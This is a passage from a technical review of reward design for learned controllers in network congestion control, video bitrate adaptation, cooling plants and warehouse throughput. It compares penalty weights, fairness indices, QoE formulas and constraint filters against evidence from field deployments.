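Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, ran several Aurora flows on an emulated 80 Mbit/s link and found that Aurora left competing flows no bandwidth. They blame the reward, which emphasises throughput and does not account for equal sharing.

Aurora's training suggests a second cause. Aurora trained alone on a link, where a sender should take all the capacity, so the arrival of a competitor is also a distribution shift. Training it against competitors under the same reward would help to separate the two causes. *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (2021) reports such an attempt with two flows in a simulated data centre, but the flows never settled into a stable equilibrium. The paper attributes this to each agent having limited information and facing an opponent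 that keeps changing. The experiment shows that adding a second flow is not enough to stabilise them, but it does not isolate the effect of the reward.

Jay and colleagues warn that training against ordinary traffic could even make Aurora worse, because it might learn to cause occasional packet loss to force other senders to back off. The reward would allow this because, on the 10 Mbit/s link, an interval with 10 per cent loss lowers the reward by 200 points, while each 1 Mbit/s that another sender gives up raises it by 833 points in every interval until that sender recovers. This behaviour is only an inferred possibility.

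The best evidence on Orca comes from an independent emulation study, *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025), which analysed 6,270 flows over 404 hours. When the buffer was one-fifth of the bandwidth-delay product (the amount of data in transit when a link is full but its queue is empty), an Orca flow got close to 100 times the average throughput of the CUBIC flows that joined it. When the buffer equalled the bandwidth-delay product, Orca dominated CUBIC if Orca started first but shared the link if CUBIC did. Mazilu and colleagues suggest that Orca behaves less aggressively when another flow already fills the link because it cannot measure the link's true capacity and lowest delay.

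### A penalty for exceeding the fair share

Mbrice and Liu (2026), in *Fair-Aurora*, a report for a university course, tried to repair Aurora's reward by subtracting a penalty:

r′ = r − λ × max(0, x − Ĉ/N).

In this formula, x is the sender's throughput, Ĉ is its estimate of the link's capacity, N is the number of flows, and λ is the penalty weight. Mbrice and Liu trained one policy for each of four weights in their own simplified simulator. They ran each policy against an unmodified Aurora for 50 episodes of 400 intervals. The retrained sender had the link to itself for the first 50 intervals.

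They scored the outcome with Jain's fairness index, which for N flows is the square of the total throughput divided by N times the sum of the squared throughputs. The index is 1 when all flows get equal shares and 1/N when one flow takes everything. For two flows, a split of 8 and 2 scores 0.74.

| Penalty weight | Mean Jain index | Retrained sender, Mbit/s | Unmodified Aurora, Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
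| No penalty (two unmodified Auroras) | 0.901 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 0.806 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.854 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | 0.876 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 5.0 | 0.638 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

Fairness rose with the weight up to 2.0 and collapsed at 5.0. Mbrice and Liu suggest that the sender trained at 5.0 may have learned to grab bandwidth while it was alone and no penalty applied, and then to hold on to it. They did not test this explanation separately.

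One test would rerun the trained policies with both senders starting together, and again with the retrained sender joining second. If the head start is the cause, most of the imbalance at 5.0 should disappear. A second test would train a new policy with the penalty active from the first interval, a remedy Mbrice and Liu propose. Both tests would need several random seeds, because the study trained only one policy per weight and one unlucky run could also explain the collapse.

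A fast start alone would not distinguish the 5.0 policy, because any Aurora policy can multiply its rate by 3.4 in 50 intervals at 2.5 per cent per interval. Filling an empty link also harms no other sender. The harm comes from keeping the link after the second sender arrives, when the penalty applies. Orca also gains an advantage from starting first, which shows that an early sender can dominate even without a penalty that applies only part of the time.

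The formula may be too weak to make a sender give up bandwidth to others. If the penalty counts throughput in the same units as the main reward, each extra packet per second adds 10 points and subtracts λ. In the 10 Mbit/s example, a sender that goes from 5 to 8 Mbit/s gains 2,500 points from the main reward and, at λ = 5, loses 1,250 to the penalty. Only a weight above 10 would make the fair share score higher.

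The capacity estimate weakens the penalty further. Mbrice and Liu multiply the sending rate by a ratio that compares packets sent with packets acknowledged. When every packet arrives, that ratio is 1, so the estimate equals the sender's own rate, regardless of the link's capacity. With two flows, the sender is penalized for half its throughput, even if the other flow has plenty of bandwidth, and the penalty for moving from 5 to 8 is only 625 points. This arithmetic doesn't explain why a weight of 5.0 did worse than 2.0, since a higher weight should make taking extra bandwidth less attractive.

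A penalty that applies only part of the time is risky whenever an advantage gained while it is off carries over into the period when it is on. A penalty tied to the number of active flows is also risky because a sender could end it by starving a rival of bandwidth until the rival gives up. No reported test has shown that behaviour, so it is also inferred.

The two unmodified Auroras scored higher than every penalised version, so on this evidence the penalty did not make Aurora fairer. Mbrice and Liu note that their baseline is much fairer than the Aurora in Liao and colleagues' tests, and think that random packet loss in training made theirs more cautious.

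The index also doesn't show which sender got more, so opposite failures can produce the same score. In a separate experiment, Mbrice and Liu raised Aurora's loss weight from 2,000 to 16,000, and the index was 0.832. They attribute the low score to the same cause as the collapse at 5.0. But in this experiment the retrained sender yielded too much, getting 1.1 Mbit/s while its rival got 2.4.

The penalty increased Aurora's throughput advantage over CUBIC. The unmodified Aurora got 9.5 times CUBIC's throughput, the version trained with a penalty weight of 2.0 got 13 times, and a version with a loss weight of 8,000 got 5.2 times. Mbrice and Liu also found that, compared with running alone on the same link, CUBIC lost an average of 24 per cent of its throughput to the unmodified Aurora, 33 per cent to the penalised version and 12 per cent to the loss-sensitive one. These losses are much smaller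 than the ratios suggest, probably because CUBIC used little of the simulated links even when running alone.

### Training several senders together

Liao and colleagues include fairness in the training reward of their controller, Astraea. It learns on emulated links with two to five flows, which all run the same policy and receive a common reward. The reward rises with total throughput and falls with delay, loss, unsteady rates and the spread between the flows' throughputs. The spread term is zero when two flows have shares of 5 and 5, and 0.3 when they have 8 and 2, so the reward distinguishes two outcomes with the same total.

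During training, a second neural network that predicts future reward receives data about every flow. After training, each sender uses only its own measurements. Senders still share bandwidth fairly because the policy allows more delay when a sender's throughput is low. When two flows share a queue, the slower one therefore keeps speeding up while the faster one backs off.

In Liao and colleagues' tests, Astraea reached an average Jain fairness index of 0.991. Mazilu and colleagues found a possible flaw in those tests. The published configuration files turn on fair queuing, in which the network equipment divides the link between flows, so even a greedy sender could appear fair. In Mazilu and colleagues' emulations without fair queuing, Astraea was still very fair within its training range of 10 to 140 millisecond round-trip times. Fairness declined when both flows had round-trip times of 160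 to 200 milliseconds. With four flows at 200 milliseconds, the first to start kept far more than its fair share of the link.

Training among copies of one policy also did little to protect other controllers. When several CUBIC flows joined one Astraea flow on a link with a very small buffer, Astraea got at least ten times their throughput. With large buffers, CUBIC filled the queue and took most of the link, because Astraea's policy avoids delay. The reward term behind that avoidance did not restrain Astraea when the buffer was very small.

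Training several flows with a shared fairness term therefore closes most of the bandwidth gap between copies of the same controller in familiar conditions, but it does not close the gap between different controllers. Hand-designed controllers do not always share bandwidth fairly with other controllers either. In the same emulations, BBRv3, which has no learned policy, took two to three times the bandwidth of an average CUBIC flow when buffers were small or moderate.

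Other researchers have tried different approaches. *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds hand-written rules to Aurora's training to keep it from raising its rate continuously. *Achieving Fairness Generalizability for Learning-based Congestion Control with Jury* (2025) aims for fairness beyond the training range. According to Mazilu and colleagues, Jury leaves throughput out of the neural network's inputs, and the network outputs only a range of possible rate changes. A separate step picks a change from that range using an estimate of how much of the link the flow already occupies. Mazilu and colleagues could not test Jury because its code was unavailable. *PolicyCache* (2026) learns anew within each flow, which avoids carrying a policy into unfamiliar networks, and reports fair results on emulated and real networks.

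### A tuner on live content servers

The most detailed account of a live deployment comes from Compira Labs, a company that tunes congestion control for video and game distributors. Cohen, Gloukhenki and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing Automated Congestion Control Customization in the Wild*, describe six years of operation. Content servers run a modified PCC Vivace, which adjusts its rate x to increase

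u(x) = αx^δ − βxL − γx × dRTT/dt,

where L is the loss rate and dRTT/dt is how quickly the round-trip time is growing. Every 10 to 20 minutes, a central program changes a few of Vivace's knobs, which include α, β, γ and δ, for each group of destinations. It tries small random variations and moves towards those with a higher reward.

That outer reward measures the distributor's own service. For television it is picture quality minus a heavy penalty for interruptions, and an example for game downloads is throughput minus loss. Other people's traffic can affect it only through the congestion that the distributor's own flows encounter. The central program could therefore raise its reward by lowering β until the sender ignored packet losses and displaced flows that slow down after losing packets. Cohen and colleagues prevent this by setting a minimum value for β, partly to be fair to other traffic.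 The minimum limits which settings the program can choose, as OtterTune's ban on durability knobs does.

The outer reward's penalty for packet loss also gives other senders some indirect protection. In Cohen and colleagues' example, an extra 1 Mbit/s justifies at most 0.1 percentage points of additional loss, compared with about 42 points under Aurora's reward.

In one Southeast Asian country, where the system delivered TikTok videos, the tuner chose settings that were sensitive to delay but tolerant of loss. Cohen and colleagues explain that mobile networks often lose packets for reasons unrelated to congestion, so tolerating loss makes sense there. The same tolerance could help a sender take capacity from CUBIC flows, and one could not tell from the reward which effect produced the gain.

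The deployment improved service. The tuned servers more than halved median game download times in North America compared with BBR. In two Latin American countries, they reduced the share of viewing time lost to interruptions by 24 and 29 per cent compared with CUBIC. Cohen and colleagues report no harm to other users, but these comparisons cover only the distributor's customers and would miss slower downloads for others sharing the same link. A suitable held-back metric would be the speed of an ordinary CUBIC download across that link, measured under both the tuned and the old settings.

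## Video streaming: a quality formula tested on real viewers

The reward for a learned video player has to represent how good a video seems to the person watching it, which is harder to measure than throughput. Researchers usually estimate this with a formula that combines picture quality, interruptions and changes in quality. Streaming services can also compare the formula with how long people keep watching.

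### How a player picks a bitrate

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks of a few seconds and stores every chunk at several bitrates. The bitrate is the amount of data per second of video, and a higher bitrate usually gives a sharper picture. In adaptive bitrate streaming, the player picks a bitrate for each chunk just before downloading it. Downloaded chunks stay in a buffer until they are played, and if the buffer runs empty, the video stalls.

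Suppose a connection carries 2 Mbit/s and the buffer holds six seconds of video. A four-second chunk at 4.3 Mbit/s contains 17.2 megabits and takes 8.6 seconds to arrive, so the video stalls for 2.6 seconds. At 1.2 Mbit/s the chunk takes 2.4 seconds, and the buffer grows to 7.6 seconds. Choosing a bitrate is hard because the player can only estimate the connection's future speed.

Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, trained a neural network to make this choice. Before each download, Pensieve receives the speed and duration of the last eight downloads, the buffer level, the previous bitrate, the number of chunks left and the size of the next chunk at each bitrate. Its reward is a quality-of-experience (QoE) formula from earlier research:

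QoE = Σ q(Rₙ) − μ Σ Tₙ − Σ |q(Rₙ₊₁) − q(Rₙ)|.

Here Rₙ is the bitrate of chunk n, q converts a bitrate into a quality score, Tₙ is the stall time in seconds while chunk n downloads, and μ is the penalty for each second of stalling. The last sum penalises changes in quality between neighbouring chunks. In the simplest version, q(R) is the bitrate in Mbit/s and μ is 4.3, so one second of stalling cancels out one chunk at the test video's highest bitrate.

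### Two sessions that swap places

Two invented sessions each play 40 seconds of video. Session A plays eight seconds at 1.2 Mbit/s and the rest at 2.85, and stalls for two seconds. Session B plays at 1.85 throughout and never stalls. With four-second chunks, session A scores 25.2 for bitrate, minus 1.65 for the change in quality and 2μ for the stall, which leaves 23.55 − 2μ. Session B scores 18.5.

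| Stall penalty μ | Chunk length | Session A | Session B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 4 seconds | 14.95 | 18.50 | B |
| 2.0 | 4 seconds | 19.55 | 18.50 | A |
| 4.3 | 2 seconds | 40.15 | 37.00 | A |

The sessions score the same at a penalty of about 2.5. A player trained with a lower penalty would learn to risk stalls for a sharper picture. If viewers hate stalls, that weight is wrong, and the player would raise its reward by annoying them.

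The last row shows that the weights can become unsuitable even if nobody changes them. The formula adds up quality over chunks but measures stalls in seconds, so halving the chunk length doubles the quality term and leaves the stall term unchanged. An engineer who moves the formula to a service with shorter chunks has to raise μ to keep the same trade-off.

To account for viewers' differing preferences, Mao and colleagues trained Pensieve separately on three versions of the formula. One version strongly favours high definition. The three lowest bitrates score 1, 2 and 3, and the next one up, 1.85 Mbit/s, scores 12. Trained on this version, Pensieve handled one recorded mobile connection by downloading the opening chunks at the lowest bitrate to fill the buffer, then jumping to 1.85 Mbit/s and staying there for nearly 80 seconds. That suits a viewer who cares only about high definition, but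 someone who would rather have a decent picture from the start would be worse off, and the reward would hardly reflect that.

In these tests, Pensieve matched or beat the best existing scheme in every setting, with average gains of 12 to 25 per cent. In an artificial network for which Mao and colleagues could calculate the best possible policy, Pensieve scored within 0.2 per cent of it. Pensieve was therefore good at maximising the formula under test conditions. But the same formula was used to train and score it, so the tests could not show whether viewers would agree with the formula.

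### The Puffer trial

Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, tested Pensieve on real viewers with Puffer, a free Stanford University website that streams live television. Puffer randomly assigned each viewing session to one of several schemes, and viewers did not know which one they had. In about a year, it streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 registered users. The main comparison ran for eight months in 2019 and covered 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of video.

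The trial compared five schemes. BBA is a rule that sets the maximum chunk size according to how full the buffer is. MPC-HM forecasts the connection's speed from the last five downloads and plans several chunks ahead, and RobustMPC-HM does the same with more cautious forecasts. Fugu, which Yan and colleagues designed, plans in the same way but forecasts download times with a neural network trained on Puffer's records. Pensieve was the only scheme trained by reinforcement learning.

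Yan and colleagues measured picture quality in decibels using SSIM, which compares each compressed picture with the original. Higher scores mean better quality.

| Scheme | Time stalled | Mean SSIM | Mean time on the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 33.6 min |
| MPC-HM | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 30.8 min |
| BBA | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 32.1 min |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 31.6 min |
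| RobustMPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 31.0 min |

Pensieve spent about 11 per cent less time stalled than BBA, the simple buffer rule, but it delivered a worse picture and its viewers stayed no longer. The difference in stalling could easily be chance, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals on time stalled were between ±13 and ±21 per cent of each scheme's average.

### Facebook's search for reward weights

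Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, took a similar approach to Facebook's web video player. Their reward for each chunk was

r = w_b × b^(v_b) − w_d × d^(v_d) + w_c × [1 if d > 0, otherwise 0],

where b is the bitrate and d is the stall time. The last term, with a negative w_c, makes every stall costly however short it is.

The team wanted to beat the existing player on both picture quality and stalling. That goal did not determine how much stalling a sharper picture was worth, so the team could not fix the reward function's five weights and exponents in advance and searched for them instead. For each candidate set, the researchers trained a policy and measured its average quality and stall rate on recorded connections kept out of training. They used a statistical model to choose the next candidates, aiming for higher quality with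 at most 5 per cent more stalling.

Far more of the weight settings improved quality than reduced stalling, so a designer who guessed the weights would probably have produced a player that stalled more. Facebook's engineers deployed policies from the region of weight settings that reduced stalls the most. The search used connections recorded from Facebook's viewers, but it ran in a simulator. It also did not establish whether bitrate and stall rate were the right quantities to improve.

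For deployment, the team replaced the neural network with a simple linear rule that approximated its choices, so that engineers could understand and check it. In simulation, this made the average stall rate 0.8 per cent worse.

A week-long test covered more than 30 million sessions. The new player raised the average bitrate by 1.6 per cent and cut stalls by 0.4 per cent. On connections slower than 500 kbit/s, bitrate rose by 5.9 per cent and stalls fell by 2.4 per cent. Viewing time, which was not part of the reward and so served as a held-back metric, rose by 0.2 per cent. Yan and colleagues point out that the overall change in stalling was within the statistical noise, so the evidence on stalls is weaker than that on bitrate.

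### How much viewing a comparison needs

The field results are much weaker than Pensieve's original gains. This may be because the quality formula is wrong, the simulator differs too much from real networks, or the measurements are too noisy to show a real improvement. The evidence is strongest for the simulator mismatch, although noise and the formula also contribute.

Stalls are rare, occurring in only 4 per cent of the streams in Puffer's main trial, so a few bad connections can decide a comparison. Yan and colleagues calculate that it takes about two years of video to reliably distinguish two schemes whose true performance differs by 15 per cent. In their original tests on real networks, Mao and colleagues played a 193-second video ten times per scheme on each of three networks, or about 1.6 hours per scheme. Repeating a video on the same network removes some of the variation, but results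 from three networks are weak evidence about the rest of the Internet.

Viewing time is even noisier relative to the effects that matter. With roughly 2.6 years of video per scheme, Puffer measured it to within about 2.5 per cent. Narrowing that to 0.2 per cent, the size of Facebook's gain, would take about 160 times as much data, or more than 400 years of video per scheme. Collecting that much would take the whole site about seven years at its early 2020 load.

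Noise can therefore explain why Puffer showed no clear difference between Pensieve and BBA in stalling or viewing time, but not why Pensieve's picture was worse. In a further trial in January 2020, Pensieve performed significantly worse than BBA even after Yan and colleagues had retrained it on speeds recorded from Puffer's viewers.

### A simulator unlike the Internet

The cleanest test of the simulator used Fugu. Yan and colleagues trained one version on Puffer's real records and another in an emulator that replayed public broadband measurements. Both versions planned with the same objective, so a bad formula could not explain a difference between them. On real viewers, the emulator-trained version did far worse than the version trained on real records, and worse than every other scheme in the trial. Pensieve depends on simulated data even more than Fugu does, because Pensieve learns to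 act rather than to forecast, and its training needs a response to every action it tries.

Retraining Pensieve on better recordings improved its performance but did not close the gap. The simulator still replayed the recorded speeds as if the player's choices could not affect them. On a real connection, small chunks often download at a lower speed than large ones. Mao and colleagues saw this in their own tests and avoided it by changing a network setting on the server.

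The simulated player seems to be less of a problem. *ReForge* (2026) uses a language model to repeatedly revise rules for picking bitrates. It tested the resulting rules, Pensieve and two other schemes on the same recorded connections, in a simulator and in a real browser player, without viewers. The ranking was the same in both. Pensieve came last, with a mean QoE of 1.86 against 2.31 for RobustMPC. If that score weights stalls much as Pensieve's reward did, Pensieve scored poorly on roughly what it was trained to maximize, and the formula does not explain the result.

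A later reinforcement-learning player did succeed on Puffer. Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Plume* that training recordings contain too many easy connections, on which almost any choice works. They sorted the recordings into groups and trained the player more on the groups it could learn most from. Their player, Gelato, ran on Puffer for more than a year, and they report significantly better picture quality and significantly less stalling, 75 per cent below the previous best scheme. Gelato also had a new design, so its success can't be attributed to the training data alone. However, in a simulated comparison that used the same learning algorithm, giving slow connections equal weight improved the results.

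### What viewers did when the score rose

Puffer also exposed a fault in the formula. Pensieve had the second-highest average bitrate of the five schemes but only the fourth-best picture quality. It sent more data than Fugu, yet its quality was 0.38 dB lower. Bitrate is a poor measure of quality because a still scene needs much less data than a football match. Pensieve's reward rose with bitrate in either case, while the other four schemes used SSIM directly.

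This measurement gap appeared in a live service, but it has not been shown to be a case of reward hacking. Pensieve also lacked the picture-quality information that the other schemes received, and Yan and colleagues note that a version with access to SSIM might do better. Nobody has reported training Pensieve on each reward and comparing the two versions on real viewers.

The most direct field test of the formula comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with about 400 million daily users. In *Towards User-level QoE*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2025) spent five days comparing the platform's existing player with two variants, one that favoured picture quality and one that favoured fewer stalls. The variant that favoured fewer stalls had the highest QoE score. Total viewing time did not differ significantly among the three players, and each led at some point during the test.

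A higher score therefore did not detectably improve what the company wanted. The formula may still rank the players correctly, since they differed by only about 0.5 per cent in quality and 2 per cent in stalling. More than 90 per cent of Kuaishou's users get through a day without a stall, so there would be little left to improve even with a correct formula.

Jia and colleagues' records give a stronger reason to doubt any single stall penalty. About 20 per cent of the active viewers they studied tolerated almost no stalling, while another 20 per cent tolerated more than five seconds. A value of μ that suits the average viewer can therefore be wrong for both groups.

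The LingXi system adjusts the player's objective separately for each viewer. After a viewer has experienced several stalls, LingXi simulates further viewing under different settings and picks the one with the lowest predicted chance that the viewer will leave. In the live test, it tuned a single parameter that controls how readily a hand-designed player picks high bitrates. The test covered 8 per cent of Kuaishou's traffic over ten days, with LingXi active for the last five. Viewing time rose by 0.15 per cent and stall time fell by 1.3 per cent. Viewers with connections below 2 Mbit/s had about 15 per cent less stalling.

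The predicted chance that a viewer will leave is another proxy, and most departures have little to do with streaming quality. When Jia and colleagues trained a predictor on all viewing records, only about 20 per cent of the departures it predicted were real. They got reliable predictions only by restricting the data to moments when the video stalled. LingXi can therefore learn how much stalling each viewer will accept, but it relies on averages over all viewers for the effects of picture quality and changes in quality.

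## Cooling plants and a warehouse line: limits or weighted penalties

A video player's stall penalty determines how much interruption is allowed in exchange for a sharper picture. Cooling plant operators often don't want a trade-off like this. They need the water to stay cold enough first, and only then want to save energy. Engineers can give a learned tuner this requirement as a constraint, which is a limit separate from the reward, or as a penalty subtracted from the reward. The best-documented live test of a tuner for commercial cooling used constraints, partly because its designers could not settle on penalty values.

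### Two chiller plants

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments by DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplies building management systems. The experiments took place at a university, where a single chiller plant cools several buildings, and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. A chiller plant pipes cold water to air handlers, where fans blow warm air across coils that hold the water. The warmed water returns to the chillers, which cool it again, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors.

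The existing controller at each site followed hand-written rules about which machines to run and what temperatures to aim for. The learned tuner, BCOOLER, took over these choices and revised them every five minutes. Its action had 12 parts, including each chiller's target temperature, the flow of water through the condensers, and the number of pumps and cooling towers in use. Its reward was the negative of the energy the chiller plant used in those five minutes.

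Luo and colleagues handle comfort and safety through constraints rather than the reward. They worked with Trane and the facility managers to write 59 constraints on actions and 24 on later sensor readings. The software can guarantee that an action constraint is met by never proposing a forbidden value, much as OtterTune bars durability knobs. It cannot guarantee that a sensor reading stays within its limits, because the reading also depends on the weather and on how people use the building.

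BCOOLER therefore predicts the readings. At each step it generates up to 100,000 actions that satisfy the action constraints. Ten neural networks combine each action with 50 measurements from the plant and predict 25 numbers, which are the average power use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of the 24 constrained readings will reach. For a reading with an upper limit u, BCOOLER discards the action if

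μ + ασ > u,

where μ is the mean of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation, and α is 1. The safety margin therefore grows when the networks disagree. If the limit is 45°F and the predictions average 44.6, an action passes with a standard deviation of 0.3 and fails with one of 0.6.

From the remaining actions, BCOOLER usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar adjustment for uncertainty. In 5 per cent of decisions it instead tries an action that looks promising but uncertain, which produces useful data. The team retrained the networks every day. If no action passes the filter, or if BCOOLER breaks a constraint by more than a tolerated amount, the existing controller takes over. Trane's staff then have to switch BCOOLER back on by hand.

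A large energy saving cannot outweigh a predicted breach, because the filter removes the action before BCOOLER compares energy use.

### The same problem with a penalty

Let J_R(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π, and J_C(π) the expected total of some cost that the operator wants to keep below d. The constrained problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

The penalised version is to

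maximise J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d),

where λ is the penalty weight. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can solve the second problem, since λ × d is a constant and the rest is just another reward. But someone has to choose λ.

Luo and colleagues could accept small breaches of the sensor limits, so penalties would have suited them in principle, but they found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values". They also found it impossible to guarantee that future readings would stay within hard limits. Their filter is a compromise that keeps the readings within the limits if the predictions are right.

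An invented example shows what goes wrong when the weight is too low. Suppose the chilled water should be no warmer than 45°F, and the reward subtracts λ for each degree above that. Warmer water saves energy, but each additional degree saves less than the one before. On a hot day the plant uses twice as much energy at every water temperature.

| Water temperature | Energy per step, mild day | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 1 | Score on a hot day, λ = 1 |
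|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45°F | 40.0 kWh | −40.0 | −40.0 | −80.0 |
| 46°F | 39.2 kWh | −39.7 | −40.2 | −79.4 |
| 47°F | 38.6 kWh | −39.6 | −40.6 | −79.2 |
| 48°F | 38.2 kWh | −39.7 | −41.2 | −79.4 |

With a weight of 0.5, the best choice is 47°F, two degrees over the limit. On a mild day, the first degree over the limit saves 0.8 kWh, so any weight above 0.8 keeps the temperature within the limit. On a hot day that degree saves 1.6 kWh, and with a weight of 1 the best choice is 47°F again. A weight that an engineer tested in spring could therefore fail in July. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) reports a similar pattern in simulated robots, where tasks that allowed a higher reward also needed a larger penalty.

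The shape of the penalty also affects whether the system stays within the limit. Suppose the reward subtracts λ times the square of the excess, and warming the water saves 0.8 kWh per degree near the limit. The reward is then highest at an excess of 0.4/λ degrees, which is 0.4 at a weight of 1 and 0.04 at a weight of 10, but never zero. *CSPO* (2026) explains that smooth penalties like this one typically have the same solution as the constrained problem only as the weight goes to infinity. Some penalties with a kink at the limit, such as the one in the table, can have the same solution at a finite weight.

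A very large penalty weight can stop a tuner from learning anything useful. In one simulated task in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a weight of 1 led to massive constraint violations, while with a weight of 5 the agent never learned to earn any reward.

### When no weight works

For some problems, no penalty weight gives the correct solution. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the example of minimising cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit, with x between 0 and π/2. If the limit is 0.5, the solution is x = π/6, where sin x equals the limit. The penalised version minimises cos x + c × sin x, and no value of c gives π/6. For any c below 1 the solution is π/2, where sin x is twice the limit, and for any c above 1 it is 0, where sin x is also 0.

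Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that if policies may choose at random and the constraint applies to an expected total, a correct penalty weight exists under mild conditions, and that it equals the extra reward from relaxing the limit by one unit. In his simulation of a factory with a carbon budget of 31.35, a learner without a limit emitted 99.08. The correct weight was 1.20, and the best policy within the budget chose at random between clean and dirty energy in one situation.

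That result is of limited help to a building manager, because a plant could meet an average limit by alternating between water that is too cold and water that is too warm. BCOOLER's constraints instead apply to the highest or lowest reading over the next 15 minutes.

The weight can also adapt, rising after a breach and falling when the system is within its limit. Rawat's factory learner did this and settled at a weight of 1.40, with emissions of 28.44 and about 4 per cent less reward than the best possible. However, the weight started at zero and rose only because the learner exceeded the budget. That is harmless in a simulation, but a tuner that learned this way on a live plant would have to break its limits to learn how much weight to give them.

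A bad weight can also go unnoticed in a mild test. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Energy Floor*, trained agents to heat and ventilate a simulated office in California on a July day. Reducing the comfort weight from 0.2 to 0.05 caused no comfort violations, because even the lowest settings kept the rooms within range. Weights matter more when comfort and energy conflict. In another simulation, *A Comparison of Classical and Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for HVAC Control* (2023) found that raising the energy weight to 0.75 saved energy but often let the temperature leave the comfort zone.

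### Savings of 9 and 13 per cent

Luo and colleagues measured the savings by alternating control each day between BCOOLER and the existing controller for three months at each site. They excluded the two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. BCOOLER used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, and stayed within the sensor limits about as often as the existing controller. These results come from real equipment in occupied buildings, so they count as observed in deployment. Luo and colleagues report no reward hacking.

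The existing controllers were a strong baseline because engineers had tuned them before the experiment. But the tests ran between the cooler and warmer seasons, and BCOOLER saved less energy in hot weather and under heavy load. The team also fixed software during the trial, and did not have time to run each version of BCOOLER through enough different weather to compare them. The results therefore support the system as a whole but do not show how much the constraint filter contributed.

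People did much of the work of keeping the plant within its limits. A chiller may not switch on and off more than once every two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so Luo and colleagues wrote separate rules for the number of chillers. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. The existing controller also sometimes took sensible actions that BCOOLER's constraints ruled out, and the team relaxed those constraints with Trane's help.

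Ramirez and colleagues argue that relaxing a stated limit openly changes the problem, while lowering a penalty weight has the same effect but can pass for routine tuning.

The filter also depends on the networks having learned how actions affect the plant. Early versions often ignored the actions, because the existing controller had rarely varied its settings and the networks could predict well from the plant's state alone. If a predicted temperature does not depend on the action, the filter passes or rejects every action alike. The usual measure of prediction error did not reveal this problem, so Luo and colleagues checked the networks against a few dozen known relationships, such as the extra energy that a second chiller uses when the load is low. They also discarded the existing controller's data, although they had about ten times more of it than data from BCOOLER.

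Constraints, like rewards, apply to measurements, which can be inaccurate. BCOOLER sometimes tried to raise the supply water to its limit of 45°F. The limit applied to a sensor in the shared supply pipe, but each chiller followed its own sensor, which read 2°F higher. BCOOLER learned to request 47°F, which gave 45°F on the shared sensor. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it is if the shared sensor is accurate. By inference, if the chiller's sensor were the accurate one, the water would be 2°F too warm while the constraint appeared to hold.

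There is little other evidence from live systems. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that deployment evidence has not kept pace with the algorithms. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14 to 21 per cent from reinforcement learning in a production data centre. It also notes that critics faulted Google's earlier claim of a 40 per cent cut in cooling energy for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

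### Fans outside the reward

BCOOLER's reward covers the chiller plant but not the fans in the air handlers. Inside the plant, where the reward included the energy used by both the chillers and the cooling towers, BCOOLER handled a similar trade-off well. It often ran the towers harder than the existing controller did, because colder condenser water saved more energy in the chillers than the towers used.

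Warmer chilled water could shift work to the fans. An air handler can first compensate by letting more water through its coil, but once the valve is fully open, the supply air gets warmer. The cooling that air delivers is proportional to its flow times the temperature difference between the supply air and the room. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) gives the heating form of this relation. If the room is at 24°C and the supply air warms from 13°C to 14°C, the difference falls from 11 degrees to 10, and the fans have to move 10 per cent more air to deliver the same cooling.

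The power of an ideal fan rises with the cube of the flow, so 10 per cent more air takes 33 per cent more power. Suppose the fans used 60 kW before the change and the warmer water saves the plant 12 kW. The fans would then use about 80 kW, and the whole building would use 8 kW more. BCOOLER's reward would still improve by 1 kWh per five-minute step.

Luo and colleagues do not report fan energy or whole-building energy use, so this shift is an inference. BCOOLER sometimes raised the water temperature, which could cause the shift, but the 45°F limit restricts how large the shift could be. Whole-building electricity use would be a good held-back metric, and the alternating days would have made it simple to compare.

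Including the fans in the reward would remove the incentive. Li and Zhang based their agents' reward on energy cost, including the cost of running fans and pumps. At the lowest settings, electricity accounted for $35.44 of the $35.51 daily cost and gas for the other seven cents, so a reward based on gas alone would have left out nearly all of the cost.

### A warehouse line that could slow itself down

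A reward can also cover only part of a production line. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control*, Li, Benosman and colleagues (2026) trained a tuner for the stations that scan and label packed parcels in an Amazon warehouse. If these stations send out parcels too quickly, the conveyors downstream become congested. Every 15 minutes, the tuner sets how much to slow (or throttle) each station.

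A reward based only on downstream congestion would be highest with the stations stopped. Li and colleagues therefore add a term for the upstream backlog, the share of packed parcels that the stations have not yet labelled:

backlog rate = (packed − labelled) / packed.

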